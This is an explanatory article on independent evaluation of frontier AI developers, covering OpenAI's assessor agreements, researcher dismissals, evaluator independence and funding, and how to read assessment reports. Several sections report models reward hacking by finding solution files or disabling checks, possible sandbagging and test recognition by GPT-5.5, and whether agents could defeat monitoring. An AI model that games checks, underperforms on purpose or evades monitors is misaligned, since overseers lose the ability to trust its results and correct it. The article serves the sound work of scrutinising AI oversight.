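The letter's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which says that evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic's money, so it could meet Anthropic's rule and still break the letter's. It also has a reason to be tactful, because a harsh report on Anthropic's safety could damage a partnership that may be worth far more than the assessment.

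Evaluators who sign such a letter also stand to gain, since the rule would keep large consultancies out of a market the evaluators want for themselves. The rule could cause trouble for smaller assessors too. Apollo Research, for example, might have to choose between selling its monitoring software to a developer and assessing that developer. The rule would also need to define "significant".

### OpenAI's four agreements

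On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations. The agreement with Apollo is the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors.

The table compares Apollo's agreement with the summer pilot and with METR's access at Anthropic.

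| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Three weeks | Began in October 2026 | Four months |
| Question | How much of its agents' activity does OpenAI monitor, and could agents defeat the monitoring? | What risks do Anthropic's models and practices create? | Do models try to subvert controls, and could OpenAI detect it? |
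| Systems | Codebase, monitor settings and internal documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims |
| Staff interviews | About a dozen researchers and engineers | Employees can share information outside the restricted categories | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
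| Redaction | OpenAI can remove sensitive information, and the assessors can't independently disclose that it did | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | A broad summary | METR's findings, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
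| Payment | METR takes none for risk assessments | METR takes none for risk assessments | OpenAI offers payment to all outside assessors |

The arrangements in the last two columns differ mainly in how they treat requests that nobody anticipated. METR can generally see any material at Anthropic outside the restricted categories, while Apollo can see material at OpenAI if it bears on an agreed claim, model and period. An assessor following an unexpected lead will therefore spend more time asking for permission at OpenAI, and OpenAI will know which lead the assessor is following.

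An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to thezvi. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistaken memories, but Apollo may learn something important and be able to tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

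The other three agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can test checkpoints from the run and search transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring more widely than in the summer pilot, but haven't settled the scope.

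Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information may be more revealing than the tests themselves, because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore them. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

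Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internal computations to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company. Thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

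What OpenAI is paying is less clear. NPR, ITPro and Mother Jones all covered the November agreements without giving any fees.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and many AI safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of it. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would have to go elsewhere.

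In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the less demanding White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

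OpenAI replies that no standard exists yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

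OpenAI is right that there is no standard, but Altman had supplied one when he compared the access to an employee's. An employee who couldn't use Slack or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do the job. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer access much closer to the promise, at least to one assessor it trusts.

There are better arguments for OpenAI's approach. Apollo has four specific claims to test, each of which could prove false, whereas an assessor with broad access and no clear question could spend months reading documents and learn little. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious about leaks. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Even Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR for the same reason.

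The limits matter most for claims that something never happened. One of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To test this, Apollo will get OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. The flagged cases would not include behaviour that evaded the monitors, so Apollo would also need a good sample of unflagged activity. If the monitors covered only 80% of agents' activity (an invented figure), a clean record would not show whether models had attempted subversion in the other 20%.

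EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo has called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. Both views could be right. Apollo's freedom to list the questions it couldn't assess is valuable because it lets Apollo report an inconclusive result honestly instead of presenting it as reassurance.

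On 14 October, METR proposed terms that would deal with several of the complaints. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it says assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This defines "employee-like" more usefully than Altman did, since employees in different jobs can have very different access.

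### The dismissals at OpenAI

A few weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The company and the researchers disagree about why they were fired.

In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI wasn't more specific.

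According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The company's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

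Balesni says the investigators named the suspected leaker as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

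Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without OpenAI's evidence, but the dismissals could weaken embedded assessment either way. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, while OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed have good reason to say as little as possible, and assessors who interview them won't learn much.

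Korbak wants developers to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a restricted category. A developer could also specify which messaging service to use and keep a record of the conversations. The record would help the developer trace a leak and help employees who had followed the rules prove it. But it would also discourage people from reporting problems in confidence, so the rules should still allow private interviews.

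## Judging the report and the independence of its authors

Most readers come across an outside assessment as a few lines in a system card. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, releases its model with this sentence: "Independent experts at Tern Testing assessed Larkfield 2 and found no significant cyber risk." The sentence could be true and still tell customers almost nothing. They should ask six questions about it, in this order:

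| Question | What the sentence leaves open | A useful answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What claim did Tern test? | Whether the model can't hack, or can but refuses to | Four skilled testers could not find a jailbreak that works on 15 of 20 hacking requests in seven days |
| On which version? | Whether Larkfield has changed the model since | Build 914; Larkfield released build 921 |
| With what harness, budget and access? | Whether the testers did more than type questions into a chat window for an afternoon | Ordinary paid accounts, Tern's own attack software, $15,000 of credits and about 200 hours of work |
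| How did Tern check the result? | Whether anyone read the answers | A specialist from each side marked every answer |
| What did the report leave out? | Failed tests, refused requests and redactions | Two passages, both containing working prompts |
| Who approved the text? | Whether Larkfield wrote the sentence itself | Tern wrote its own report, and Larkfield could only request redactions |

The answer about the version is a warning sign, because Tern didn't test the build that customers are using. A real system card may not even tell readers enough to find this out. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often omit the assessor's methods and sometimes don't name the assessor, so readers don't know whom to ask.

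### The claim and the version

In its May 2026 guidance for outside assessors, OpenAI separates claims about how much a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. An assessor measuring how much a model can do should use whatever tools and software bring out its best performance, while one comparing models has to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A shared setup may suit one model better than another, so a model that ranks low in a fair comparison may be capable of much more than it showed.

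METR's time horizons are comparisons of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR gives every model the same tasks and uses a small set of harnesses. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models instead of comparing new scores with old ones.

The other main guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The network asks assessors to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. The guidance covers only tests that software marks, such as question benchmarks. It leaves out red teaming, AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, the parts that most need judgement.

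OpenAI's guidance covers more of this subject, but OpenAI has an interest in how others assess its models. Still, much of its advice would make those models look more dangerous, which is a reason to take the advice seriously.

Even a careful result can go out of date when the product changes. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers often switch on a new tool or relax a filter, which can change how dangerous a product is. They want assessors to list in each report the conditions under which its findings hold, and to withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

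A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Companies that host models sometimes compress them or limit how much text they can process, which can make the models less capable. The International Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

### What the harness and the budget do to a score

An AI agent working on a long task can run out of room for everything it has read and done. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier work and keeps what the agent still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction. An assessor whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

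OpenAI now asks assessors of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This is a sensible minimum for OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a common harness for comparing different companies' models. Readers of such a comparison should ask whether OpenAI's software gives OpenAI's models an advantage.

The token budget can matter even more. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and results were still improving at 100 million. The score at that budget is therefore a lower bound on what the models could do.

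AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a larger example. On short hacking tasks, the best recent models had an 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete four times out of five) of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. The sevenfold increase from the larger budget equals about 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate.

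Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped at 10 million could have accurately reported that every model failed.

More tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. A report should therefore show whether the score was still rising when the test ended, which a single number can't do.

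### Checking that the score is real

Models sometimes score well without doing the task. They may look up the answers online, find a solution file left on the test machine, or disable the check they are failing. This is called reward hacking, and it can account for much of a headline result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR stopped counting successes that human reviewers had identified as reward hacking.

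How cheating was counted made a far bigger difference to a later model's score. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

Neither way of counting attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. A reader needs the score under each method and the number of attempts affected.

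Other faults can push a score in either direction:

| Fault | Usual effect on a capability score | What to look for in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | How many successes a person read, and how many the assessor disqualified |
| Contamination: the model has seen the questions or can find the answers | Too high | Whether the questions were private or new |
| Refusals | Too low | How many tasks the model refused |
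| Broken tasks, such as ones with missing files | Too low | Whether someone confirmed that each task has a solution |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Whether the assessor read the model's reasoning |
| A lenient or harsh AI marker | Either | How often the marker agreed with human experts on a sample |

Assessors can also inflate a score by accident while trying to bring out a model's best performance. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and report the best result. If the prompts make no difference and the model has a 50% chance of getting each answer right, the standard deviation of each score is:

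√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

The best of 20 independent scores will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If the average is 50% and the standard deviation is about 7 points, the best score will be about 63%, and the extra 13 points are luck. The International Network says that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same questions is one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of work. It advises assessors to choose prompts using one set of questions, often 70% to 80% of the total, and to calculate the final score on questions they haven't looked at.

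Sandbagging is the hardest fault to rule out, because a model may recognise the test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores could block its release or get its knowledge removed. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

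Apollo's result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 had no inclination to sandbag or behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Even if a model never mentioned being tested, that wouldn't settle the question, since it could recognise a test without writing that down.

Finally, a report should state how uncertain its numbers are. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350. Quoting only the estimate would make the measurement sound much more exact than it is.

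### What the report leaves out and who approved it

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens by disclosing that METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lawyers may need to check a report for trade secrets. The reason for requiring approval from communications staff is less clear, since their job includes protecting the company's image. METR deserves credit for putting this disclosure where readers will see it before the findings.

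When a text changes after the developer has seen it, the best protection is to publish both versions. METR (2026) did this with its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic was expected to revise the section, so METR released its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the differences. It also promised another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion.

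Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the risks and information it excluded, and to explain whether the reason was lack of time, lack of relevance or a refusal by the developer. They say that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and its objections should be recorded so that readers can see which ones the assessor accepted.

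Readers should also check what each organisation named on a report's cover did. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies joint tests by the government institutes in the measurement network. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. Kenya's staff are rightly among the exercise report's authors, but a report that names ten organisations doesn't provide ten independent confirmations of its result.

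### Who chose the assessor and who paid

Adan and colleagues set three conditions for independence. Assessors must be free to use their own judgement and publish what they find, able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and able to continue their work over time. An assessor can meet one condition and fail another, for example if it is free to publish but depends on a developer's credits to repeat its tests.

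The usual safeguard is a promise that payment won't depend on the result, but an assessor paid in full for a harsh report may still worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues blame disasters in financial auditing, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron, on auditors' similar dependence on a few large clients for most of their income.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An AI assessor that earned the same amount from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and 11 to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for outside tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit for AI might have to be higher, at least for assessors that do no other work.

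Evaluators still have good reasons to charge fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should receive a fair market price for their work, as evaluators do in established industries. Fees let a firm hire specialists, keep them between projects and refuse a badly designed job without waiting for a donor's approval. Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the outcome, and no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates.

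METR has chosen to rely on donors, but donors who fear losing control of AI may be more willing to fund alarming findings than reassuring ones. METR has still published reassuring findings, such as its conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement. Its greater weakness is that it needs developers to keep inviting outsiders in, a concern that affected its report on the Hugging Face attack. Donations can't remove that pressure, because only developers can provide access to their models.

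METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any remaining ones in each report. Readers can check a report for this disclosure. If a report from any assessor doesn't mention funding, free tokens or the developer's right to approve the text, readers should ask about all three.

### Staff, investors and buyers

Many people who know enough to assess a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. METR's founder and Miles Brundage both came from OpenAI. Their experience helps them know where to look, but former employees may also own shares in the company or have friends there. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations involving that developer.

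Brundage and colleagues would bar the leader of an audit from directly owning shares in the company being audited, and would make everyone else involved disclose theirs. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and assessors. With so few experts available, a long wait could leave nobody to do the work. A recent employee of the developer might instead take on one narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

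An evaluator's investors can create a less obvious conflict of interest. Apollo's published rule covers money from the companies Apollo evaluates, but it doesn't mention a fund that owns part of both Apollo and a developer. Such a fund could lose far more from a damaging report on the developer than it would gain from Apollo's fee. Apollo took venture capital after publishing the rule, so a client or reader could reasonably ask for a list of its investors and their stakes in AI companies.

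An assessor can suddenly lose its independence if a developer buys it. The developer gets the firm's staff, methods and secret test questions, and perhaps what the firm has learned about competitors. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, any OpenAI rival that had shared information with Goodfire would have wanted to know who could now read it.

Security companies and consultancies are less worrying buyers of testing firms, but their interests can still affect the work. A company that sells protection against attacks on AI has a reason to want its testers to find frightening problems. If the owner hopes to sell services to the developer, it has a reason to be lenient, and Accenture's ownership of Faculty raises this concern in Anthropic's case.

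A contract can deal with some of this by requiring the assessor to tell clients about a planned sale, delete their data on request and let them cancel. These terms protect the client more than the public. Readers of an older report should check who owned the assessor when it did the test, because another company may have bought it since.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the assessor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for letting a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or paying them from a central fund. Its model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. An equivalent board for AI could discipline bad auditors, require developers to change auditors periodically, and stop auditors selling other services to the companies they audit.

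Brundage and colleagues like the idea of a board but would leave most of the auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They wanted progress on new ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026.

A central fund would free assessors from worrying about their next fee. But unless the regulator could also require developers to provide access, assessors would still depend on the companies for it and have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

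### How much assurance a report gives

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which help readers judge how far an assessment can support its conclusions. They also give rough cost estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the assessor sees | What the assessor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, its reasoning, some internal documents and a few key staff | Gaps between the documents and what people do; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
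| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the assessor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data, and any person or decision that matters | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
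| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The wording of a conclusion should match the level. At AAL-1, an assessor might write that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the assessor could add that it had rerun the developer's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the developer to fund the assessment, so Faculty could not reach that level under its present arrangement with Anthropic.

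A typical assessment in a system card probably falls short of AAL-1. Most assessors use a model much as a customer would, without internal documents or interviews. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect. But they count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

Some engagements don't fit neatly on the scale. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for months and had unusually deep access, as an AAL-2 assessor would, but it examined only one kind of danger, not the whole company. METR's six researchers at Anthropic are closer to AAL-2. Readers should be wary of a developer that claims a level because its assessor met one of the requirements.

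Readers should also be careful with the word "audit", which METR declined to apply to its own work in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under the rules of some other professions. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and SaferAI, all of which could get more work if developers adopted the AAL scale. That is no reason to reject the scale, but companies that would have to pay for the audits may see the costs and benefits differently.

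### Whether the findings change a release

Developers often fix the problems outsiders find, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT Agent, in its safeguards against biological misuse and in its tests of gpt-oss. Examples of an outside assessor's report delaying a release are much harder to find.

Many faults may take only a few days to fix, so a developer that launches on time may still have acted on the findings. But the best-documented fixes are to safeguards and tests, which a developer can change without delaying the launch. A finding that the model itself was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of the developer's commitment.

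Reviews can also arrive too late to influence some decisions. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is dated May, so it could improve Anthropic's argument and influence later decisions, but not any the company made in February.

The published record probably also understates assessors' influence in some cases and overstates it in others. Developers usually get to fix problems before the report comes out, so readers may never learn how bad the first results were. They also have reason to publicise the faults they repaired and keep quiet about advice they ignored. Transluce's planned work on release decisions at OpenAI could help.

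Until then, the most useful evidence is the dates on which the assessor delivered its findings, the developer decided to release the model, and the developer made each fix. If Tern delivers its report on Friday afternoon and Larkfield launches on Monday morning, the report probably had little effect on the decision to release.
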